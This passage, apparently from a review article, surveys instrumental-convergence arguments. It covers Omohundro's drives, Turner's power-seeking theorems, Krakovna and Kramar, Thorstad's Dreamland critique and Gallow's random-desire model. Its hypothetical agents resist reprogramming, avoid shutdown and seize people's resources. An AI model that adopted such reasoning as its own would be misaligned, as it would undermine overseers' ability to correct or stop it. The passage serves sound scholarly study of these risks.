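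Replication reduces the need for self-protection when the copies can replace one another, but not when each copy adds wins of its own. Suppose only 1,000 wins are available in total, any surviving copy can collect them all, and each copy independently has a 0.7 chance of surviving. With three copies, making one perfectly safe raises the chance that at least one survives from 0.973 to 1. That protection is worth giving up at most 27 wins, compared with 300 for a lone robot. But if each copy can win 1,000 games of its own, protecting each one is still worth giving up as many as 300 wins, however many others survive.

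Omohundro also argued that copies would keep protecting themselves because each is more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. Someone may have tampered with another copy, or an error may have damaged it. In the 2012 chapter, he accepted that a robot with the broadest goal would sacrifice itself if it became convinced that another system was equally dedicated and could use its resources better.

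Copies may also come into conflict. If the utility function rewards "games won by this robot", "this robot" refers to a different machine in each copy. Even though their programs are identical, each machine would gain by taking another's processors or tournament place. Copies that all value the total number of wins have no such reason to fight, though they may disagree about how to increase it if they have learned different things.

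### Resources

The chess robot needs computing power and could spend money on chess books and tutors, so Omohundro concludes that it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. The argument applies to many other goals because nearly all of them use the same few resources, which he lists as space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work). In September 2007 he described rational self-improving systems as "devices for converting resources into expected utility".

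In his view, more resources can't make a system worse off, because it can leave the excess unused. Getting them early is better, since the system can then use them for longer and stop others from taking them first. Most resources are in space, so a system with a long enough time horizon has a reason to go there. Even a machine designed to play chess may therefore have a reason to build a spaceship.

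Spare resources are harmless only if keeping them takes no time, money or effort, and acquiring them usually takes some. Each additional resource also tends to help less. Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, pointed out that each addition to a program's memory generally speeds it up by less than the one before. Suppose the chess robot can win at most 1,000 games, wins none without a computer, and halves the number of games it doesn't win with each computer it acquires. Acquiring each computer takes time worth 50 wins. The first adds 500 wins, the second 250, the third 125 and the fourth 62.5. A fifth would add only 31.25, so the robot stops at four.

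If there is no ceiling, the robot may have no reason to stop. It can keep building robots, and each new robot may add as many wins as the last. Omohundro suggested giving systems goals with built-in limits on resource use, though he thought the pressure to acquire more would remain.

A system that has a reason to acquire resources may have no reason to take them from people. Omohundro lists trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder as possible methods, and the choice between them again depends on how much the system would lose by using each. In his 2012 chapter, he argues that a much stronger system can take control of a weaker one's resources. When the two are more evenly matched, a fight wastes resources on both sides, so both gain from agreeing not to fight.

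He also suggested a defence for weaker systems, which he called energy encryption. The weaker system scrambles its stored energy in a way that only it can reverse, and discards the key if a stronger system takes it over. The stronger system then gains nothing by attacking and does better by trading.

The chess robot's utility function gives no value to what other people lose, so if nobody can catch or punish the robot, it will steal a computer whenever stealing takes less time than earning one. Laws and retaliation can deter it without changing its goal, but only while people are strong enough to enforce the laws or retaliate.

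### Efficiency and self-improvement

The robot can also try to win more games with the resources it already has. An improvement in efficiency uses resources once but helps for as long as the robot runs, so the robot should make it early, provided it will run for long enough afterwards. Suppose that rewriting its search algorithm takes time in which it could have won 50 games, and gains it one extra win in every ten games. The rewrite makes up for the lost wins after 500 games, so a robot with only 300 games left should keep the old algorithm.

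From this drive Omohundro derived what he called the resource balance principle. A system should divide each resource among its parts so that a little more of it would help every part equally. His example was two programs that share a fixed amount of memory. Suppose they have 30 units between them, and that with $m_1$ and $m_2$ units they take $100/m_1$ and $400/m_2$ seconds. The total time is lowest where an extra unit would save both programs the same amount:

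$$\frac{100}{m_1^2} = \frac{400}{m_2^2}, \quad\text{so}\quad m_2 = 2m_1.$$

The first program should get 10 units and the second 20, for a total of 30 seconds. An even split would take 33.3 seconds. Omohundro applied the same principle to the sizes of the heart and lungs, and to which memories a system should keep.

Improving its own design is especially valuable to an agent because it makes every later action more effective. Omohundro concluded that any sufficiently powerful AI system will want to improve itself, and doubted that barriers would stop it from doing so. A system that can't edit its own code could build another system with the improved design, hire outsiders to act for it, or run improved code on top of the old program.

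Each of these workarounds takes effort and risks a mistake, however, so the conclusion holds only if the expected improvement outweighs both. The system must also understand its own design well enough to predict what a change will do. In his 2008 lecture, Omohundro emphasised that a change that subtly altered the system's goals could make it behave badly, by its present standards, for the rest of its existence. He therefore expected systems to study themselves carefully and state their goals explicitly before changing anything.

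### Goal preservation

Suppose the owners want to reprogram the chess robot to play checkers as well, which would cut its chess wins from 1,000 to 500. The robot judges this plan by its current utility function, which gives no value to checkers, so it has a reason to resist even though it would value checkers after the change. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (2020) states the strongest form of the argument: a system that cares only about maximising its utility function, and can predict that an action will alter that function, will never choose that action.

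A rational system would sometimes change its own utility function, and Omohundro described three such cases in 2008. In the first, the utility function refers to itself. For example, it might reward the length of time for which the function stored in the system has the value zero, which the system would maximise by replacing the stored function with one that is always zero. In the second, a system might delete parts of its utility function that it doesn't expect to need, if storing them takes up a lot of its memory. The third, which he credited to Carl Shulman, involves a threat of revenge. A system could give itself a desire to retaliate even when doing so would harm it, and then show its new utility function to possible attackers, who would have reason to believe the threat.

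In 2013 Omohundro added cases where a system would accept changes to its goals because the alternative is worse. A defeated military system might accept new goals that preserve some of its old ones if it would otherwise be destroyed. The chess robot would agree to learn checkers if its owners would otherwise scrap it, because it would still get 500 wins instead of none.

Gallow describes an agent that can achieve its goal only by letting the goal change. The agent wants to press the left of two buttons as many times as possible. Pressing the left button makes it want only to press the right one, and pressing the right one restores the original desire. It could keep its present desire only by never pressing the left button. If it lets the desire change, it presses the left button every other time. The case is artificial, and Gallow does find a bias towards preserving desires in agents whose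 desires are drawn at random.

What the robot would preserve also depends on how the designer wrote the goal. The robot will probably store a count of its wins in memory. If the utility function rewards a high stored count, the robot can raise the count without playing, and protecting its goal no longer has much to do with chess. Omohundro thought designers could avoid this by writing the function in terms of what they want to happen in the world.

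Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) raise a more basic objection in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to an end, from ends-rationality, which is choosing ends for good reasons. They argue that an agent can abandon a goal without violating means-rationality, the only kind the instrumental convergence thesis relies on.

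In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows that she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She doesn't press it. She paints on the first day, while she has the goal, and stops on the second, when she no longer has it. On their view, she never fails to take a means required by a goal she has at the time.

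Critics who discussed the paper online replied that Marian makes her mistake on the first day, when she decides not to press the button. She still wants a blue wall then, and she knows that she won't finish it unless she presses. Southan and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They accept that it is normally irrational for an agent to ensure that it will later lack the means it needs, but they make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because the agent will no longer have the goal when it fails to achieve it. One critic answered that an agent is irrational when it fails to take the necessary means to its goal, and that Marian fails to do so while she still wants the wall to be blue.

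The critics are right about the kind of agent Omohundro had in mind. Let $u_0$ be the agent's present utility function, $u_t$ the one it will have at time $t$, and $s_t$ the state of the world at that time. If utility adds up over time, Omohundro's agent chooses the action that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t u_0(s_t)\Big].$$

The agent judges every later state by its current goal, so a Marian who reasoned this way would press the button, and the chess robot resists learning checkers. An agent that maximised $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t u_t(s_t)\big]$ would judge each state by the goal it had at the time, so it would see no loss in giving up chess. But it would have a reason to switch at once to a very easy goal, such as losing at chess. An agent that looked only one step ahead might not care whether its goal changed afterwards.

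Southan and colleagues claim that having a goal doesn't by itself make it irrational to give the goal up. They don't predict that AI systems will abandon their goals. If they are right, one can't infer that a system will resist reprogramming just because it has a goal. One also has to know how it evaluates futures in which its goal has changed. For example, a robot that cared only about today's game might lock the laboratory door until it had won, and then let its owners reprogram it to play checkers.

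## Theorems on survival and options in Markov decision processes

The chess robot guards its plug because its utility function counts future wins, and a robot with a different goal might not. A claim about agents in general has to specify how many goals give an agent a reason to stay switched on. The best-known attempt is *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), published in final form at a conference in 2021. They proved that in many simple environments, most goals make it best for an agent to stay on and keep its options open. They were partly responding to critics who thought people expect machines to seek power only because they imagine machines are like humans.

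### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process models choice as moves between states, each with a reward, where the next state depends only on the present state and action. Suppose a robot stands in a lobby with two doors. One door leads to a station where the robot shuts down for good, and the other leads to the first of three connected rooms. The robot can stay in any of these rooms indefinitely or move to either of the others, but it can't return to the lobby. The lobby, the station and the three rooms are the states. Each action in this example has one certain result, but in general an action can lead to several states with different probabilities.

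The reward function $R$ assigns each state a number, which the agent receives on every step it spends there. Shutdown is one of these states, and the agent keeps receiving its reward forever, even though the robot is off. That reward measures how well a future without the running robot serves the robot's goal, and it would be zero for the chess robot.

A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards matter to the agent. A reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its full amount. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 on every step for ever is worth $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \ldots = 10$, and with $\gamma = 0.5$ it is worth 2. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and the value of following policy $\pi$ from state $s$ is

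$$V^{\pi}_R(s,\gamma) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t)\Big],$$

where $s_t$ is the state after $t$ steps. An optimal policy is one with the highest possible value, written $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$.

Patience can change which door is best. Suppose the rewards are 0.6 for the station, 0.2 for the first room, 0.9 for the second and 0.5 for the third. If we rescale the values so that receiving $x$ for ever is worth $x$, shutting down is worth 0.6. Walking through the first room and settling in the second is worth

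$$(1-\gamma)\times 0.2 + \gamma\times 0.9,$$

which is 0.55 when $\gamma = 0.5$ and 0.83 when $\gamma = 0.9$. An impatient robot therefore shuts down, and a patient one goes to the second room.

### Power as an average over goals

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Money gives a person power in this sense because it helps with many aims, and someone in handcuffs has little power because most aims are out of reach. To measure it, they take the optimal value of a state and average it over many reward functions:

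$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is a probability distribution over reward functions, representing uncertainty about the agent's goal, and $\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}$ is the average over goals drawn from it. The formula subtracts $R(s)$, the reward for the present state, because the agent has no control over where it already is. The factor $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ turns a total that would grow without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1 into an average reward per step.

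Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A robot at the station can only stay there, so its POWER is the average reward of one state, 1/2. A robot in the first room can be in the best of three rooms from the next step onwards, so its POWER is the average of the largest of three rewards, 3/4. With $k$ connected rooms, its POWER is $k/(k+1)$.

A robot that is permanently shut down can't do anything but still scores 1/2, so the scores are meaningful only for comparing states. The definition also assumes that the agent can find the best policy for any goal. Turner and colleagues point out that, under this assumption, a person has the power to win the lottery, because some policy picks the winning ticket. For agents with limited knowledge, they suggest replacing the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows.

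### What "most" means

A state's POWER depends on the distribution $\mathcal{D}$. If $\mathcal{D}$ contains only the goal of being at the station, the station has the most POWER of any state. To get a result that doesn't depend on the choice of $\mathcal{D}$, Turner and colleagues take any set of rewards and consider every way of rearranging them among the states.

Suppose the rewards for the station and the three rooms are 8, 5, 3 and 1, in some order. There are 24 possible orders. The station gets the 8 in six of them, and a room gets it in the other 18. A sufficiently patient robot goes wherever the 8 is, so it shuts down under six arrangements and stays on under 18. Turner and colleagues call the full set of arrangements an orbit. They rearrange distributions over reward functions in the same way, and a single reward function is just a distribution with all its probability in one place.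 For any two quantities $f$ and $g$ that depend on the distribution, they write $f(\mathcal{D}) \geq_{\text{most}} g(\mathcal{D})$ if, for every $\mathcal{D}$,

$$\big|\{\mathcal{D}'\in \text{orbit}(\mathcal{D}) : f(\mathcal{D}')>g(\mathcal{D}')\}\big| \ \geq\ \big|\{\mathcal{D}'\in \text{orbit}(\mathcal{D}) : f(\mathcal{D}')<g(\mathcal{D}')\}\big|.$$

The vertical bars mean "the number of". The word "most" is stronger than the definition, which allows a tie. For instance, if every state has the same reward, rearranging the rewards changes nothing and every policy is equally good.

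### The two main theorems

For an agent that starts in state $s$, each policy determines a list of how often the agent will visit each state, with later visits discounted. Let $F(s)$ be the set of these lists. Turner and colleagues say that $F(s)$ contains a copy of $F(s')$ if swapping some pairs of states turns every list in $F(s')$ into one in $F(s)$. From the station, the robot can only stay there for ever. Swapping the station and the first room turns this into staying in the first room for ever, which a robot in the first room can do. The first room's set therefore contains a copy of the station's set, as well as other lists.

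One theorem is about POWER. If $F(s)$ contains a copy of $F(s')$, then for every $\gamma$ from 0 to 1,

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) \geq_{\text{most}} \text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s',\gamma).$$

The other is about what an agent should do. Suppose actions $a$ and $a'$ lead to parts of the environment that the agent can't reach any other way, and that what it can do after $a$ contains a copy of what it can do after $a'$. Let $P_{\mathcal{D}}(s,a,\gamma)$ be the probability that $a$ is optimal in state $s$ for a goal drawn from $\mathcal{D}$. Then

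$$P_{\mathcal{D}}(s,a,\gamma) \geq_{\text{most}} P_{\mathcal{D}}(s,a',\gamma).$$

The proof matches each goal that favours shutdown with one that doesn't. For any assignment of rewards that makes the station the better choice for the lobby robot, it swaps the station's reward with the first room's. Staying in the first room is then worth exactly what shutting down was worth before, and shutting down is worth less, so the robot should go into the rooms. Different assignments remain different after the swap, so at least as many favour the rooms as favour the station.

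For the lobby one can calculate the exact share. Suppose there are $k$ rooms and the rewards are independent draws from one continuous distribution, so that ties have probability zero. A robot with $\gamma$ near 1 cares almost entirely about where it ends up. It shuts down only if the station has the highest of $k+1$ rewards, and each of them is equally likely to be the highest, so

$$P(\text{avoids shutdown}) = \frac{k}{k+1}.$$

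This is 75 per cent with three rooms and 99 per cent with 99 rooms. A robot with $\gamma$ near 0 compares only the station and the first room, so it avoids shutdown half the time, no matter how many rooms lie beyond.

### Shutdown, delays and detours

Exact copies are rare outside small examples, so Turner and colleagues also studied agents that maximise only their average reward over an endless future, the limiting case $\gamma = 1$. If such an agent can reach the shutdown state and at least one other state where it could stay for ever, at least as many arrangements favour ending up elsewhere as favour shutdown.

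The same is true of any single state in which an agent could stay. A robot that can stop anywhere in a room will probably not stay in the exact centre forever, since under most reward functions some other spot is better, though it may well cross the centre on its way there. It can't pass through shutdown to reach another state, so if its goal favours any other final state, it has to avoid shutdown. In the video game *Pac-Man*, a player who runs into a ghost immediately reaches a single final state, while a player who avoids it can still reach thousands. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghost, including those unrelated to the game's score.

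An agent that cares only about its long-run average reward also has no reason to avoid a finite delay, whereas the chess robot fitted a lock to its socket only if this didn't take too much time away from chess. Suppose the lobby robot must spend 100 steps at zero reward forcing the door before it can settle in a room worth 0.9 per step, while the station is worth 0.6. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the room is worth only $0.99^{100}\times 0.9 \approx 0.33$, so the robot shuts down. With $\gamma = 0.999$ it is worth about 0.81, so the robot forces the door. At $\gamma = 1$ no finite delay matters. The result about shutdown is therefore strongest for agents with no deadline and much weaker for a robot on a short errand.

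An action that leads to more POWER can still be the worse choice for most goals. Turner and colleagues prove this with a small environment, and the following layout gives the same numbers as theirs. A short road leads to a junction with two places to stay. A long road leads to a third place to stay, from which the robot can go on to the junction. With evenly spread rewards and $\gamma$ near 1, the long road gives the robot a POWER of 3/4 and the short road 2/3. But the long road is best only if the third place has the highest reward of the three, which is true for one third of goals. For the other two thirds, it only delays the robot's arrival at the junction.

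Turner and colleagues assumed a finite number of states, an agent that observes the full state, and an optimal policy. They wrote that their results do not prove that superintelligent systems will seek power. They conjectured that very patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. However, the theorems above only compare sets of options, and the lobby robot can keep all its options without taking anything from anyone.

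### Taking resources from a region

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) had already proved a result about resources in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, using a different model. They divide the universe into regions. At each step the agent allocates resources to the regions and acts in each one, and the resources in a region determine what the agent can do there. The agent's utility is the sum of separate utilities for the final states of the regions.

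They call a plan within one region a "cheap lunch" if it returns all the resources it uses and at some point produces new ones. Their example is building solar panels, which eventually collect more energy than it took to make them. Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in some region $i$, and a cheap lunch there uses only resources that the agent's best plan leaves idle. Then at least one optimal plan includes gathering resources in region $i$. If those resources would also let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal plan includes gathering them.

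Benson-Tilsen and Soares extend the result to agents that do care about the region. Let $u$ be the most utility the agent can get from the other regions without region $i$'s resources, and $u^+$ what it can get from them with those resources. Let $\Delta u_i$ be the largest difference that the state of region $i$ can make to the agent's utility. Every optimal plan gathers resources in region $i$ if

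$$u^+ > u + \Delta u_i.$$

Suppose people live in region $i$, and the agent can get 100 units of utility elsewhere without their resources and 130 with them. If the state of the region can change the agent's utility by at most 20 units, the agent takes the resources. If it can change the agent's utility by 40, the theorem doesn't apply, and the agent's choice depends on which states of the region it prefers.

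An agent that cares about a region doesn't necessarily protect the people in it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe a toy universe in which each region is a string of ones and zeros, and the agent wants as many ones as possible, with some regions counting for more than others. It can destroy a digit to gain a unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to turn a zero into a one. In a region it doesn't care about, it destroys all the digits, or all but one, if there are enough zeros elsewhere to turn into ones. In a region it does care about, it destroys digits or turns them into ones until at most one zero is left, so people who valued their zeros would lose all of them, or all but one, in either kind of region.

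This result doesn't rely on counting goals, and it applies to any agent that meets its conditions. It depends heavily on those conditions, however, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that the theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. In practice, the important question is whether the agent could take resources near people without using many of its own. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think it could, because a square metre of land receives around $10^7$ joules of sunlight a day and carries around $10^8$ joules of chemical energy in living matter. Those figures measure what an agent could gain, but not what it would lose if people fought back or stopped trading with it. In this model, the agent trades only for as long as trade brings in more than force. The model also places the agent outside the universe it acts on, so nothing in that universe can damage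 it unless the modeller adds a special rule. This makes self-protection awkward to represent.

### Agents that are not optimal

Real systems rarely follow optimal policies. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that the counting argument also applies to non-optimal agents, as long as they are retargetable. An agent is retargetable if changing its settings, such as its reward function, can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another.

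Let $A$ and $B$ be two sets of outcomes, and let $p(B\mid\theta)$ be the probability that an agent with settings $\theta$ brings about something in $B$. Suppose that whenever the settings favour $A$, there are $n$ ways of rearranging them that favour $B$, and that no two of these rearrangements ever produce the same settings. Then in every orbit

$$\big|\{\theta' : p(B\mid\theta') > p(A\mid\theta')\}\big| \ \geq\ n\,\big|\{\theta' : p(B\mid\theta') < p(A\mid\theta')\}\big|.$$

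In a simplified *Pac-Man* with three outcomes, the player runs into a ghost, eats a cherry or eats an apple. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. The ghost has the highest utility in two of them and a fruit does in the other four, which is twice as many, so $n = 2$. This result improves on the 2021 theorems, which guaranteed only that shutdown would not have a majority. It also covers agents that choose outcomes at random, because a random choice falls more often in the larger set. It doesn't cover an agent that runs into the ghost whatever its settings.

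In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game full of traps, an early learning algorithm called DQN never gets out of the first room. No change to the rewards can make it leave, so it isn't retargetable in this way. A better explorer might learn to fetch a key from the first room or a sword from another. It stays if the key gives more reward and leaves if the two rewards are swapped. Turner and Tadepalli infer that more capable learning methods will be more retargetable. They thought the learning agents of 2022 did not resist shutdown because they couldn't learn such complicated sequences of actions.

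In the same game, the result depends on whether the settings assign rewards to moves or to what the player sees at the end. Suppose that climbing down a ladder is the only one of the five possible first moves that doesn't kill the player. If the rewards are for moves, at least four times as many arrangements of the settings favour a deadly move as favour the ladder. If they are for what the player sees at the end, most arrangements favour survival. Turner and Tadepalli regard agents that choose by final outcomes as both more useful and more worrying. That gives them a reason to focus on the second case, but the reason comes from how people will use AI systems and is not part of the theorem.

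### Goals learned in training

Developers choose a reward function deliberately rather than at random, and they train the agent with it. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the agent's behaviour and adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) account for this training by considering only the goals for which the agent's behaviour during training was optimal, which they call training-compatible goals.

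Many goals can be compatible with the same training. In the game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent on levels where a coin was always at the far end, so both reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level were compatible with the training. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar imagine such an agent in a new situation, where it can either shut down or carry on, but can never return to a state that it visited in training. Rearranging the rewards of the unfamiliar states doesn't affect how well a goal fits the training, so the counting argument applies to these states. Let $n$ be the number of unfamiliar states to which the agent can return often enough that the discounted number of visits is more than one. Ignoring ties, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the compatible goals then favour avoiding shutdown. If the agent reaches a state after one intermediate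 step and then stays there, the discounted number of visits is $\gamma + \gamma^2 + \ldots = \gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is more than one whenever $\gamma$ is above 1/2.

In this version the shutdown state pays its reward only once, while the other states can pay repeatedly. The result depends on the assumption that no reward is negative, because an agent that lost a point on every step would be better off shutting down. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the agent learns a goal, and that training is equally likely to pick any of the compatible goals. *The Veto Variable* observes that their proof therefore replaces the assumption of optimal behaviour with another idealisation.

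CoinRun is evidence against treating every goal that fits the training data as equally likely. A goal picked at random could have sent the agent anywhere in the changed levels, but the agent behaved almost as it had in training. More generally, counting the possibilities that fit the training data poorly predicts what a neural network will learn. Suppose a network trained to tell cats from dogs gets ten new photographs. All 1,024 ways of labelling them are compatible with its training, and only one is entirely correct, yet trained networks label most new photographs correctly.

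### Dreamland

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad tests the counting argument by replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states called Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland can move from any state there to any other but can never leave, and it only does something like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and Turner and colleagues' theorem then implies that most reward functions favour entering it.

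In the lobby example, suppose the door to the station now leads to $m$ dream states, while the other door still leads to $k$ rooms. With independent rewards and a discount factor near 1, the highest of the $k+m$ rewards is equally likely to be anywhere, so the robot stays out of Dreamland with probability

$$\frac{k}{k+m}.$$

With three rooms, this is 3/4 for one dream state, 1/2 for three, and 1/10 for 27. Adding dream states turns a strong tendency to avoid the harmless option into a strong tendency to choose it, even though the rooms are the same and the robot is just as harmless.

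Thorstad concludes that defenders of the theorem face a dilemma. If they accept that agents would go into Dreamland, designers can easily remove the danger by giving every agent a Dreamland. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all the dream states are much alike and value them similarly, they give up the assumption behind the original count, which treated every state's reward as separate.

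The second reply is better. If the robot's goal gives all the dream states the same reward, they amount to one draw from the distribution however many there are, and the probability of staying out is 3/4 again. But if the goal doesn't distinguish between the three rooms either, they also amount to one draw, and the probability falls to 1/2. Counting outcomes is informative only if an agent's goal treats them as different.

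A defender can say that useful goals distinguish more outcomes when the agent stays on. A chess robot's goal concerns how many games it wins, which can vary greatly while it is running but is fixed once it starts counting sheep. Such a robot would stay out of Dreamland, however large Dreamland was, so Dreamland is not an easy way to make dangerous agents safe. But this defence depends on what the robot's goal is about, as Omohundro's original argument did. Tarsney similarly argues that results that require substantial assumptions about goals or environments give only limited support to a thesis about a wide range of both.

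### Goals that the agent doesn't have

Even if everyone agreed on which outcomes to count, an agent acts on its own goal, not on rearranged versions of it. Thorstad illustrates this with a choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping these values would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. If the options also include blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, there are 24 ways to assign the four values to the four acts, and 18 of them give a crime the highest value. This is the same 3/4 as for the robot with three rooms, but it doesn't follow that three quarters of people in Thorstad's position commit crimes. Adding more crimes to the list raises the share of arrangements that favor a crime without making him any more likely to commit one.

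He applies this to an agent that ranks shutdown highest. Most rearrangements of its values would make it avoid shutdown, but that doesn't mean the agent got its present values by luck. If its designers trained it reasonably well and it can learn what people value, it might have been very unlikely to end up with any of those rearrangements.

Turner and colleagues had seen part of this problem. They noted that some arrangements may be likelier than others in practice and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they thought it might still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. A small change to the count shows what is at stake. Suppose training is $w$ times as likely to produce a goal that ranks shutdown highest as it is to produce a goal that ranks any particular one of $n$ other outcomes highest. The agent then avoids shutdown with probability

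$$\frac{n}{n+w}.$$

With $n = 3$, the probability is 3/4 if $w = 1$ and 1/10 if $w = 27$. The theorems assume equal weights and give no way of estimating $w$.

The best reply to Thorstad is that training may fail to favour safe goals, or may even work against them. CoinRun shows that an agent can do well throughout training and still have learned the wrong goal, so good behaviour in training doesn't guarantee a large $w$. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes how training could strengthen harmful goals. A system with such goals might behave well because it expects its supervisors to penalise anything else, and training would then reward the behaviour and reinforce the goals behind it. If this happens often, $w$ could be well below 1. Thorstad answers that known cases of wrongly learned goals mostly involve very simple systems, and that language models trained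 on a large part of human knowledge understand instructions much better. This is now an empirical dispute about what training does to a system.

Turner has moved towards the critics on this point. A footnote in Turner and Tadepalli cites his 2022 argument that reward changes a network during training but doesn't ensure that the network will pursue reward in new situations. He has since rejected attempts to predict what training will produce by counting possible goals or functions, and has described his own two papers as irrelevant counting arguments. The proofs are still correct for the agents they describe. *The Veto Variable*, which draws on the same theorems, accepts Turner's caution and leaves open whether the most advanced trained systems represent shutdown as undesirable.

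## What agents with randomly drawn goals would choose

Turner's theorems concern agents that add up rewards over time. The philosophers Gallow and Tarsney each drop that assumption and ask what a rational agent would probably do if we knew nothing about its final goals. Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis is mostly false, because an agent with random goals has no general tendency to protect itself or gather resources. Tarsney concludes that nearly any agent has a use for more power, although we often can't predict from this what the agent will do.

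### Random desires

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and calls its final goals desires. A "world" is a complete history of everything, including whatever happens after Sia is gone. The number $D(W)$ measures how well world $W$ satisfies Sia's desires, and $P_A(W)$ is the probability of $W$ if Sia performs act $A$. Sia performs the act with the highest expected utility.

What Sia would choose depends a lot on how much detail a world includes. Suppose Sia can either go on calculating digits of pi or stop to gather more computers. If worlds record only how many digits Sia knows in the end, the same world could result from either act. Gallow calls this a "small world" decision. In a "grand world" decision, worlds also record which act Sia chose, so no world could result from two different acts, and Sia can have desires about the acts themselves. Gallow thinks real agents face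 grand world decisions. A Sia that loves calculating may not want to take time away from it, even to calculate faster later, and we shouldn't rule out such a preference.

The distinction affects which acts can be best. Suppose Sia can bring about any world it likes for certain, or do something with an uncertain result. In the small world version, the uncertain act is never better than all the others, because its value is an average over the worlds it might lead to, and an average can't be higher than the highest number in it. In the grand world version, Sia might choose the uncertain act because it dislikes knowing the future. Gallow proves that in any grand world decision, every act is the best one under infinitely many possible desires.

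This doesn't count against instrumental convergence, which is a claim about what agents are likely to do. To test that claim, Gallow needs a probability distribution over desires, and chooses one with three properties:

- We expect every world to satisfy Sia's desires equally well, to some degree $\mu$.
- Each world is as likely to exceed $\mu$ by a given amount as to fall short of it by that amount.
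- Learning how much Sia likes some worlds tells us nothing about how much it likes the others.

It follows that for any two acts with different expected consequences, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer $A$ to $B$ as to prefer $B$ to $A$. The difference between their expected utilities is

$$\sum_W \big[P_A(W)-P_B(W)\big]\big(D(W)-\mu\big).$$

Each term is distributed symmetrically about zero, and the terms are independent, so their sum is also distributed symmetrically about zero. This holds whatever the acts are. For example, if Sia must choose between letting someone switch it off and preventing this, and will have no further choices after that, it is equally likely to do either.

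### Acts that leave less to chance

When there are three or more acts, some can be more likely than others to be the best. Suppose act $A$ leads to one world for certain, $B$ and $C$ each lead to one of two worlds with equal probability, and the value of each world is drawn independently from the same normal distribution. The average of two independent values tends to be closer to the mean than a single value, so $B$ and $C$ tend to have less extreme expected utilities than $A$. That makes $A$ more likely to be the best act, and also more likely to be the worst. Sia chooses $A$ about 37 per cent of the time, and $B$ and $C$ about 32 per cent each.

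Gallow proves that with normally distributed values, Sia's chance of choosing an act in a grand world decision rises with

$$\lVert P_A\rVert=\sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}.$$

This is 1 for an act with a certain result and about 0.71 for one that leads to either of two worlds with equal probability. It gets smaller as an act leaves more to chance.

With $n$ acts available, Sia chooses each one with probability at least $1/2^{\,n-1}$, which is 25 per cent for three acts and 12.5 per cent for four. This bound comes from the extreme case of an act that spreads its probability over a huge number of worlds, so that its expected utility is very close to $\mu$. Such an act is best only if all $n-1$ others fall below $\mu$, and each does so half the time. In a one-off decision, no act has more than a 50 per cent chance of being chosen, because it must beat every other act and it beats any particular one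 only half the time.

Gallow sees little connection between leaving less to chance and the items on Bostrom's list. If Sia improves its own mind, it can't predict which choices it will make afterwards, so self-improvement probably leaves more to chance. Survival may also leave more to chance if Sia tends to disrupt its surroundings. An act can also be more likely than its alternatives and still be very unlikely. When people pick a number between one and a billion, they are more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't choose either.

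### Keeping desires and keeping choices open

Gallow found two more biases in decisions with several steps. Suppose Sia can either keep its present desires and then choose between $a$ and $b$, or accept new desires that will make it choose $a$. If it cares only whether it gets $a$ or $b$, it never has a reason to accept the new desires, and has a reason to refuse them whenever it prefers $b$.

In the grand world version, Sia may also care whether its desires change. It can reach three worlds: keeping its desires and getting $a$, keeping them and getting $b$, or changing them and getting $a$. If the values of these worlds are independent and come from the same distribution, each world is equally likely to be the best. Sia keeps its desires in two of the three, so it keeps them with probability 2/3. Gallow claims only that the probability is above one half.

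This bias depends on which choices are available. Suppose Sia could also accept a different set of new desires that would make it choose $b$. Two of the four worlds would then involve keeping its desires, so Sia would be as likely to keep them as to change them. If there were more ways to change, each leading to a different world, Sia would probably choose to change. Gallow accepts that the bias won't appear in every decision, but expects it in many. The argument also assumes that Sia judges the future by its present desires. Southan and colleagues deny that rationality requires this.

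Gallow argued in *Instrumental Convergence?*, an online draft with readers' comments, that Sia's bias against changing its desires does not mean it must also protect its life. A dead Sia no longer has its desires, but it has not changed them. A history in which Sia dies can also satisfy its desires very well, just as people can want things to happen after their deaths.

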